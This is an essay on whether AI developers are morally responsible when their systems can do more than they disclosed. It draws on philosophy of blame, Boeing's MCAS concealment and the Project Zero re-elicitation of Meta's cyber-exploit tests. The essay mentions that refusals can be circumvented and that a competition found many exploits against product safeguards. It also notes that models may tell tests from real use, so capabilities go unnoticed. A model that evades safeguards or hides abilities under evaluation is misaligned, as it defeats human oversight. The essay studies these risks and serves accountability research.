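# The Moral Responsibility of AI Developers for Systems More Capable Than They Acknowledged

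## What it takes to be responsible for what a system does

An AI developer can release a system that can do more than the developer has said. The developer may have lied, tested the system carelessly, or done everything anyone could reasonably ask. When the extra ability leads to harm, people ask whether the developer is to blame, and whether that depends on what the developer knew beforehand and could have done. Philosophers have long asked the same questions about the moral responsibility of individual people.

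The way developers make AI models complicates the question of responsibility. Most models today learn from data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers don't program the models' abilities line by line. They find out what a model can do largely by testing it, and tests can miss some abilities.

Suppose a company sells access to a model that writes and repairs software. Its published documentation describes the model as a programming assistant that can point out security flaws in short pieces of code. A customer with modest skills uses it to break into a hospital's records system, where the staff have left a known flaw unrepaired. The intruder copies patients' files and shuts the system down for two days. Whether the company is responsible depends on which of several senses of the word is meant.

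### Five things "responsible" can mean

The most basic meaning of responsibility is causal. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, under which the company need only be a cause of the break-in, even a minor one. The company's conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Here the set contains the intruder's intention, the hospital's unrepaired flaw and the company's model. Without the model, the other conditions do not suffice, so selling it was a cause, and so was neglecting the repair. The company might object that the intruder could have used a rival's model, but the objection fails on this test because the conditions that actually produced the break-in included this company's model.

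Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of moral blame, and it requires more than causing a harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Blame seems out of place, even though the person clearly caused the explosion.

Accountability means being answerable to others. The hospital can fairly expect the company to explain how its model came to help the intruder and to repair what it can, even before anyone has settled whether the company was at fault, and even if it turns out not to have been. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for deserving resentment, punishment or a demand for an apology, which is close to blameworthiness. Other philosophers defend the wider idea under a different name. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026),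 a philosophical account of how people should supervise AI systems that act with some independence, builds on Kiener's notion of "strict moral answerability", which is strict in roughly the legal sense that the duty to answer does not depend on proof of fault.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept a penalty. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country such as England or the United States, the hospital would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the duty's scope. Other rules do not require fault. Under strict liability, a producer is liable for a defective product however careful it was. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, notes that such vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution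 from whoever bears it. A company can therefore be liable without deserving blame, and it may also deserve blame for conduct that no law forbids.

These four senses concern responsibility for the break-in after it has happened. "Responsibility" can also mean a forward-looking duty to act. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), in a discussion of military AI, summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which frames this sense as the question of whose duty it was, or is, to do something. The company arguably had a duty to test its model before selling it. After the break-in, it has a duty to cut the intruder off and to tell others who may be at risk.

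What a developer can be blamed for depends on what duties it had beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* derives the scope of responsibility for a past harm from the obligations that preceded it, and Porter and colleagues hold that someone deserves blame only if they fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. A developer can therefore be blamed for not discovering an ability only if it ought to have looked for it. Porter and colleagues also hold that a duty should be practically achievable for whoever bears it. What the developer ought to have looked for therefore depends partly on what it was able to look for, and a large laboratory may have a duty to search more thoroughly than a small one.

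The model can cause the break-in but cannot be morally responsible for it. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act differently, while other philosophers argue this because the systems lack consciousness or understanding. The prevailing view among philosophers, however, is that institutions are moral agents, and Porter and colleagues ultimately reduce a company's agency to that of its members. This creates a practical difficulty, because a company knows things only through its people, and the engineer who saw a worrying test result may never have met the person who wrote the public description.

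### Control

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name a control condition and a knowledge condition for blame, each necessary and the two together sufficient.

The control condition requires that a person had enough power over an action or outcome for blame to be fair. On a standard reading, this means the person could have done otherwise. Porter and colleagues ask whether the actor could in practice have chosen not to be a cause, and they give duress as an example of something that would remove that choice. The software company easily meets the condition, because it could have delayed the sale, restricted the customers or watched for misuse. A rival's launch date puts pressure on a company, but not enough to count as duress.

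Suppose instead that thieves copied the model and the intruder got it from them. The company had no control over what happened during the break-in, but it had earlier controlled how well the model was guarded. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility derivative. *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a condition for responsibility that isn't met at the time of an event may have been met at a suitable earlier time, and the judgment then traces back to that time. A company that lets anyone download its model is in a similar position, because it controls whether to release the model but cannot call the copies back.

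Some philosophers deny that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who does something for his own reasons while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. If Frankfurt is right, the control condition is easier to meet than the could-have-done-otherwise formula suggests, and a company that released a model for its own reasons is not excused by the fact that something else would have forced the release anyway.

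### Knowledge, and the man at the treadmill

The knowledge condition requires that a person be aware of certain things, or be able to become aware of them, before blame is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on this condition gives an example. John presses a button on a wall, acting freely but with no good reason to do it. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing still, and she falls and breaks an arm. For blame to be fair, John may need to be aware of four things.

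To be responsible, John may need to know what he is doing under the relevant description. If he mistakes the button for a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill. Or he may know what the button does but have no idea that Mary is there. In either case he seems to have an excuse, unless he is to blame for his ignorance. Similarly, the software company knows that it is selling a model, but it may not know that it is selling *a model that can break into a hospital's network*. Most disputes about undisclosed abilities depend on whether the developer knew of them.

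John may also need to be aware of the moral significance of what he does, but philosophers disagree about what this takes. Some think he must believe that the act is wrong, while others think he need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the fact that Mary will get hurt. The difference matters for a company whose staff sincerely believe that powerful security tools do more good than harm when everyone has them. They know that some intruders will benefit, but they think selling the tools is right anyway. If the sale is in fact wrong, they have an excuse on the first view but not on the second.

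Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee the consequences of an act to be responsible for them. Some hold that John must have believed Mary might break her arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Applied to AI, the specific version would excuse nearly everybody. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers who release a system into an open-ended setting typically cannot anticipate and test every way someone might use it. No one at the company could have foreseen the particular hospital or day, though they could easily have foreseen that an intruder might harm someone. Writers on the subject also tend to require reasonable foreseeability rather than actual foresight, meaning that a reasonable person in John's position could have expected the harm.

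The last item is awareness of alternatives. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that blame is appropriate only if the person believed that other courses of action were open and understood what they meant. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, and thinks that a person who is sure of having no alternative can still deserve blame, as long as that belief plays no part in the decision. The dispute seldom matters for developers, because a company that sells a model knows it could wait. A related item on the Internet Encyclopedia's list, awareness of *how* to do the thing in question, may matter more. A company can be aware that it ought to stop its model from helping intruders without knowing how to do so.

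### Why belief is usually enough

The name "knowledge condition" is slightly misleading. In philosophy, knowledge ordinarily requires good grounds as well as true belief. Gideon Rosen offers a case to show that blame does not require good grounds. Dorfman wants to kill his wife and buys a powder that a chemist tells him is arsenic. The chemist is a notorious liar who sells sugar to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman has no good reason to believe him. This time the powder really is arsenic. Dorfman puts it in his wife's tea and she dies. He did not know that it was arsenic, because his evidence was too poor, but he is just as blameworthy as if he had known. Many philosophers conclude that the condition requires true belief rather than knowledge.

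Suppose one of the company's testers once saw the model get into a practice network but could not make it happen again. A single unrepeated run is thin evidence. But if the managers believed the model could do it and still sold it as a harmless assistant, then on this argument they cannot defend themselves by saying they never strictly knew.

Some philosophers think responsibility requires a belief that is reasonable or justified as well as true. This has the odd result that Dorfman's gullibility counts in his favour. Others drop the requirement of truth, because they think a person who defies what he takes to be morality is culpable even if he is wrong about morality or the facts. On that view, a company that believed its model was dangerous and hid the supposed danger would deserve blame even if the model was harmless.

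Developers often suspect that a system is dangerous without believing that it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. Strictly, being unable to rule out a danger is not the same as believing that it exists. But Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible, and does it anyway, can be blameworthy without believing that it is wrong, because uncertainty about harming others is itself a reason for restraint. If he is right, developers who only suspect that a model is dangerous can still be blameworthy for releasing it.

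### What a model can do, and what its developer says

In the hospital case, the belief about the model's capability matters most. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists the two separately. The listed capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, while the propensities include discriminatory bias and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways.

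A system can fail at a task because it lacks the capability or because it has the wrong propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but is biased about gender or age, so it produces poor schedules although it is capable of the best ones. The paper also notes that more capability always helps on a task, whereas a propensity usually has a suitable range, and a system can fail by having too much or too little of it. For example, suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average, but a system that is too cautious might take the $10, and one that is too reckless might try for the $500.

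The practical danger for a developer is confusing propensity with capability. A model that declines to attack a practice network gets the same score as one that is unable to attack it. If the software company's documentation says that the model refuses to help intruders, it is describing propensity, and an intruder who gets around the refusals can use the underlying capability. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI products. A model can also be dangerous without being misaligned, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank, observes. The primer separates whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended from what it can enable someone to accomplish.

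Finding out what a model can do is called elicitation, and it takes effort. The tester tries better prompts, gives the model tools such as a command line or internet access, lets it make many attempts and keeps the best, or builds a program that guides it through a long task step by step. Further training can also bring out abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, reports that research has found gains from such techniques comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. A tester who types in a simple question and records the answer may therefore be describing a much weaker system than the one an intruder will end up using. Testers also can't be sure they have found the most a model can do. The Singapore Consensus says that, for harmful behaviour, the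 worst an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

Acknowledged capability is what the developer has told the public, its users or a regulator that the system can do, usually in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, test results and safety features. If the system can do more than that, the developer has understated its capability, whether deliberately, carelessly or innocently. A company can understate without writing a false sentence. "In our tests the model did not break into the practice network" may be true, but a hospital's security officer will read it as a claim about what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how they were elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration.

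### Four positions a developer can be in

Put what the company believed next to what it published, and four positions come into view.

1. The company knew and said so. Its testers believed that the model could break into a network like the hospital's, and the documentation told customers and regulators as much.
2. The company knew and said less. The testers believed the same thing, and the documentation described a programming assistant.
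3. The company could have known. The testers believed that the model was not up to it, and a fuller effort, within the company's means, would have shown them otherwise.
4. The company could not have known. No test then available would have brought the ability out.

The candid company and the silent one had the same beliefs, so they meet the knowledge condition equally well. But the silent company's understatement may also be among the causes of the break-in, because hospital staff who read an honest account would have had a reason to repair their flaw sooner. For the candid company, the remaining question is whether it should have released the model at all, since a warning does not make every release acceptable.

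*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) compares two models of responsibility, which correspond to the difference between knowing and being able to know. Under a model based on intention and culpability, an actor is responsible if it chose freely and had "actual knowledge" of the facts. Under a model based on risk and negligence, an actor is responsible if it caused the damage and should have understood and avoided the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. A company that ran a weak test in good faith is not responsible under the first model but may well be under the second. Much then depends on whether its ignorance was culpable, meaning that it resulted from an earlier failure for which the company is to blame. A company that avoids a test so that it can deny knowledge is a special and worse case of culpable ignorance.

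As for the company that could not have known, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which deals with tools very like the one in the hospital example, warns against backdating accountability to a time when nobody could have foreseen the harm. It holds that unforeseeability weakens the basis for blame but does not erase the toolmaker's causal contribution or every duty that comes with its role. The result may be a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The paper also discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to close such gaps by holding everyone causally relevant to a bad outcome fully morally responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless other considerations override the default. The proposal would give the hospital someone to hold responsible, but it would weaken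 the connection between responsibility and fault.

If blame depended only on knowledge, a company that disclosed what it knew about its system's capabilities would be as blameworthy as one that knew the same and stayed silent, which is hard to accept. Blame would also be heaviest for a developer that knew what its system could do, lighter for one that could have known, and absent for one that could not have known. The eight cases that follow test whether blame falls in that order.

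## Boeing's MCAS, flight software more powerful than the regulator was told

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a program in the flight computer, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave it wrong readings. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, and followed rules that engineers had written. During development Boeing made it much more powerful but did not tell the officials who decided how much training pilots would need. The case is useful here because Boeing's emails, test records and later admissions document the gap between what the company knew MCAS could do and what it told those officials.

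### What the software could do

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recounts that Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. The engines changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a tight, high-speed turn that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires as a test, the nose tended to rise and the control column went slack in the pilot's hands. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

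In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS work at low speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. MCAS had worked only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8, but now it worked at speeds as low as about Mach 0.2, including those around take-off and landing. These speed figures come from the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, a 2021 settlement in which prosecutors filed a charge but postponed any trial.

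The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing had already built a gentler version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### What Boeing told the FAA and the pilots

One group in the FAA decides whether an aircraft is airworthy, and another decides how much training its pilots need. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because simulator training would cost airlines far more. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the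 software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabiliser.

In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, which was true at the time. After the redesign, Boeing told the airworthiness staff about the wider speed range but did not tell the training group, which provisionally approved the computer course in August 2016.

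That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS working at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague answered that "it wasn't a lie", because nobody had told them. Boeing admitted to the Department of Justice that both men then kept the change from the training group. When an official there asked the chief pilot about the simulator session, he left out the change. In January 2017 he reminded the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying it was "way outside the normal operating envelope", the range of conditions in ordinary flight. The final report required only the computer course, and neither it nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS.

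In 2012 a Boeing test pilot flying a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot found the outcome "catastrophic", a word the FAA reserves for failures likely to kill several people. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House committee found six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 that mentioned the slow reaction, but no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

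Boeing replied to the committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers, by name and as a "new" system. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS's existence from the FAA, but objects to how Boeing described it. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the emails and minutes the report quotes are Boeing's own, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret them.

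### The crashes and the criminal case

On 28 October 2018 the nose of a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia kept dropping during a flight. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat told the crew to use the cut-out switches, which cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the log that they had used the switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing's first safety bulletin after the crash did not mention MCAS, though a message to airlines on 10 November did. Four months later MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

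In the 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility for a conspiracy to defraud the United States, carried out through the two pilots. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The total included $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million, which was Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

Boeing has accepted responsibility for the fraud, but no court has found any individual guilty of it. Prosecutors tried only one person, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS, and in March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of wire fraud. The verdict means that prosecutors had not proved that crime beyond reasonable doubt, not that the FAA had accurate information. Boeing's admissions don't prove anything against Forkner either, because he was not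 a party to them.

The case against Boeing also ended without a conviction. The Department of Justice later decided that the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion. The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case* breaks this down into $444.5 million for the families, another fine of $243.6 million and over $455 million for compliance and safety.

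Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but had no power to refuse on that ground, FlightGlobal reported. The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled in March 2026 that the department had not violated their rights. In May it declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

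### Lying, misleading and withholding

Lying is saying something you believe to be false. Misleading is saying something true, or at least defensible, so that the hearer will draw a false conclusion. Withholding is leaving someone ignorant or mistaken by staying silent.

Boeing misled the FAA by describing MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, which was technically accurate but made a new function sound like an old one. It also withheld the ten-second test from the agency.

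It is harder to say whether anyone lied. The pilot who wrote "it wasn't a lie" had a point, because the 2015 briefing was accurate when Boeing gave it, and someone who repeats outdated information in good faith is not lying. The January 2017 email is closer to a lie, since Boeing admits that its author knew about the wider speed range by then. But airliners rarely fly near a stall at any speed, so a defender could argue that MCAS still activated only in abnormal conditions. The email was at best a half-truth, and it encouraged the training group to keep believing something false.

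Withholding information is wrong only where there is a duty to disclose it. The technical pilots had such a duty because their team's job was to give the training group whatever was relevant to its decision. Boeing had also created the false belief itself, and if you tell someone something, learn that it is no longer true and know that they are still relying on it, you ought to correct it. An AI company is in the same position if it publishes a description of its model and later finds that the model can do more.

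Many people think misleading is less bad than lying. In one story, men hunting Saint Athanasius met him on a river, failed to recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was near. He answered that he was not far away, and they hurried on. One argument for preferring this to a lie is that the hunters drew the false conclusion themselves and so share responsibility for it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects this argument in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). She replies that mugging a careless victim is no better than mugging a careful one. She allows exceptions, such as a courtroom, where a lawyer can be expected to press a witness who gives an evasive answer.

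The FAA was in a weaker position than that lawyer. It relied on Boeing's technical pilots to tell it what mattered, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. I don't think a company in Boeing's position deserves much credit for choosing its words carefully.

### If nobody had been hurt

Boeing would have wronged the training group and the pilots even if no sensor had ever failed and every MAX had landed safely. The training group had to make a safety decision based on false information, and the pilots flew with a risk they had no chance to weigh. The criminal charge fits this view, because the offence was obstructing the FAA's work. Boeing admitted to a conspiracy that began in November 2016, almost two years before anyone died.

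The decision to approve the computer course belonged to the training group, and Boeing's pilots kept quiet because they feared the group would say no. Their silence may have changed nothing, since the group could have approved the course anyway. A harmless understatement is a smaller wrong than it might seem, especially when the missing fact is trivial.

It also matters that the understatement was deliberate. A company that describes its product inaccurately after an honest and careful search has made a mistake but hasn't deceived anyone. Deceit is blameworthy from the day it starts, regardless of what follows. Philosophers discuss, under the name of moral luck, whether the deaths make Boeing more blameworthy than an equally deceitful company whose sensors happened to work.

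### Pilots, airlines and the regulator

Understating what a product can do also keeps other people from knowing what they need to protect themselves. Boeing had decided that MCAS needed no redesign to cope with a faulty sensor because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and deal with it, yet it left MCAS out of their manuals. Indonesian investigators, cited by the House committee, thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly.

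This makes the pilots less blameworthy because they did not know what they were fighting, and their ignorance was not their fault. The same act makes Boeing more blameworthy because it weakened a safeguard on which Boeing's own safety case depended. Blame is not a fixed sum, so one party's blame need not rise whenever another's falls.

The flight on 28 October landed safely after a third pilot found the right switches, even though his manual had no information about MCAS either. A crew could therefore survive without knowing about MCAS, but it would be unfair to blame the later crews for failing to do so. Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator, even without the barrage of unrelated warnings that the accident crews faced.

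People who were deceived are excused only for failing to act on what was hidden from them. The Lion Air captain left a vital clue for the next crew out of his log entry, and Boeing had not prevented him from recording it. The FAA's training group has a good excuse for approving the computer course, but the airworthiness staff had heard about MCAS's wider speed range. An international panel of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups within the FAA, which made its implications hard to see. The panel thought that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special review, which would probably have found the danger. Boeing's vague descriptions and the FAA's poor internal communication both contributed to the agency's incomplete understanding of MCAS.

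The argument is weaker for the Ethiopian crash. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, though it still kept the ten-second test secret. Boeing's blame for the second crash rests more on what it had learned from the first. It knew that a single bad sensor could set off MCAS and overwhelm a crew, yet it was still defending the decision to leave MCAS out of the training manuals in January 2019.

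### What an understatement proves

The 2013 minutes show that Boeing employees expected the words "new function" to cost money. They do not show that anyone thought MCAS was dangerous, and at that time it was still the weaker version. Although people seldom hide what they think is harmless, the documents do not establish that the understatement reflected guilty knowledge.

On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS at about eight in the morning, and a little over three hours later Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. The timing looks like a cover-up, but his surprise in the simulator that November suggests that he did not know. If so, he made the March request in good faith, and his blameworthy silence began only when he found out.

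A difference between what a company writes internally and what it tells outsiders is better evidence. Six internal documents recorded a catastrophic result that the FAA never received, so at least the people who prepared and approved them had the information. An investigator could make the same comparison between an AI company's internal test reports and its published model card, though this would show only what someone at the company knew.

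### The defence that nobody knew the whole

Knowledge of MCAS was scattered within Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, did not know about the test either. The technical pilots learned about the wider speed range months after the redesign. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. That conclusion favours Boeing and comes from a negotiated settlement, so it deserves less weight than the facts Boeing admitted against its own interest. However, Teal's and Leverkuhn's interviews are consistent with it.

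If blame requires knowledge, and no employee knew everything that made MCAS deadly, perhaps no employee is to blame for the deaths. This defence has some force, because there is no good evidence that anyone at Boeing put all the facts together and let the aircraft fly anyway. The person who came closest may have been an engineer who asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and raised concerns about repeated activation in June 2016. Colleagues reassured the engineer or dismissed the concerns. It would be perverse to blame the engineer for asking the right questions more than people who never asked them.

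But the defence does not excuse the understatement itself. To correct the training group's mistake, an employee needed to know only that MCAS's speed range had grown and that the group still believed otherwise, and Boeing admits that two employees knew both. Someone who conceals one important fact cannot plead ignorance of the others, particularly when the officials he kept it from might have discovered them.

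The defence is weaker still for the company. Boeing decided who reported to whom, and it put a chief engineer in charge of a design whose engineers did not report to him. Teal told the committee that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Any large developer faces the problem of many hands, which is how to share out blame when many people each contribute a little. But Boeing had the power to bring its scattered knowledge together. After the crashes it made all its engineers report through the company's chief engineer, a change it could have made before the MAX flew.

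## Meta's cybersecurity tests and the developer who did not know

Two Boeing employees knew that the company's description of MCAS was out of date and kept quiet. A developer can also understate what a system can do without knowing it. It may report that a model lacks an ability because the model did badly on a test, when a better test would have brought the ability out. Meta published results of this kind in 2024, and two Google researchers repeated some of its tests two months later.

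### What Google's researchers changed

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of security tests that Meta's team built for language models. Some of the tests measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The team generated programs of about 100 lines, planted a weakness in each, and asked the models for an input that would trigger it. In one group of tests, the weakness was a buffer overflow. The program copies the user's input into a fixed-size space in memory, so an input that is too long overwrites a number stored next to that space. A model scored 0.5 for changing the number and 1.0 for changing it to the right value.

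The team ran these tests on Meta's Llama 3 and Code Llama models and on other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, thought that Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. Each model received a program's source code and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Human researchers guess, run the program, see what happens and guess again. So Glazunov and Brand used a system called Naptime, in which a model could reason at length, look through the code, run short scripts to do arithmetic, and use a debugger to see what the program was doing as it ran. The model could make several separate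 attempts of up to 16 steps each, and software checked whether any of them had worked.

GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 in Glazunov and Brand's tests. They also reran Meta's original prompt, both once and many times, so their results show how much each change contributed.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
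| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

With Meta's prompt, 20 attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, and all its successes were partial. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the model reason and work on a running program, and repeated attempts added the rest. Meta's team also queried each model several times but averaged the scores, whereas an intruder needs only one success.

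The two weaker models gained much less. Glazunov and Brand noticed that their prompt, like Meta's, did not mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. When they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72, so even their more careful test had understated the model's ability.

On another group of tests, in which the model has to crash a program, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Part of that gain was spurious, because some of the programs had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. Once Glazunov and Brand removed that solution, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

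Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, cites the rise from 5% to 100% as evidence that Meta's elicitation was extremely poor. That criticism of the method is fair, but the scores came from an OpenAI model. Glazunov and Brand did not test any Llama model, so their results do not show how far Meta understated its own models' capabilities.

A model could also score well on these tests without being dangerous, because the programs always contained a flaw, and finding the right place to look is much of a real security researcher's work. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to that work, and Stein-Perlman agrees that the model had no dangerous cyber capability. So Meta was probably right that language models would not yet disrupt cybersecurity, but its test did not justify that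 conclusion, and Meta was wrong about how well the models could do on its own challenges. Later that year, Meta published another round of tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which included a study of how much the models helped people.

### One model, two laboratories

In another comparison, Anthropic tested its own model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The model, a version of Claude known informally as Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

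Anthropic acknowledged that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He allows that there might be a good reason for this, but thinks Anthropic should have given it. Either way, Anthropic could report 0.21 as the result of its own procedure, but it knew that someone else had got more out of the model, so it could not reasonably have believed that this was the most the model could do.

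Sometimes a model's result changes only because the scoring does. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to give the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

### How well anyone can measure in late 2026

These results date from 2024 and 2025, and the models are now old. Testers have much harder tasks today, but they also have more to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains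 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November version adds tasks that would take people far longer. At that rate, tasks that were hard enough in spring can be too easy by autumn.

Time horizons are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty about how long people take hardly changes the doubling time. But a systematic error in those human times could move an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 either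 way, so a reported horizon of 10 hours might be 4 or 23.

Abilities that no program can check are even harder to test than those Meta studied, where a program either crashed or didn't. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. That may show that the models lack judgement, but testers have no automatic way to confirm it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release, because more models can now tell a test from real use.

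### Three ways of not knowing

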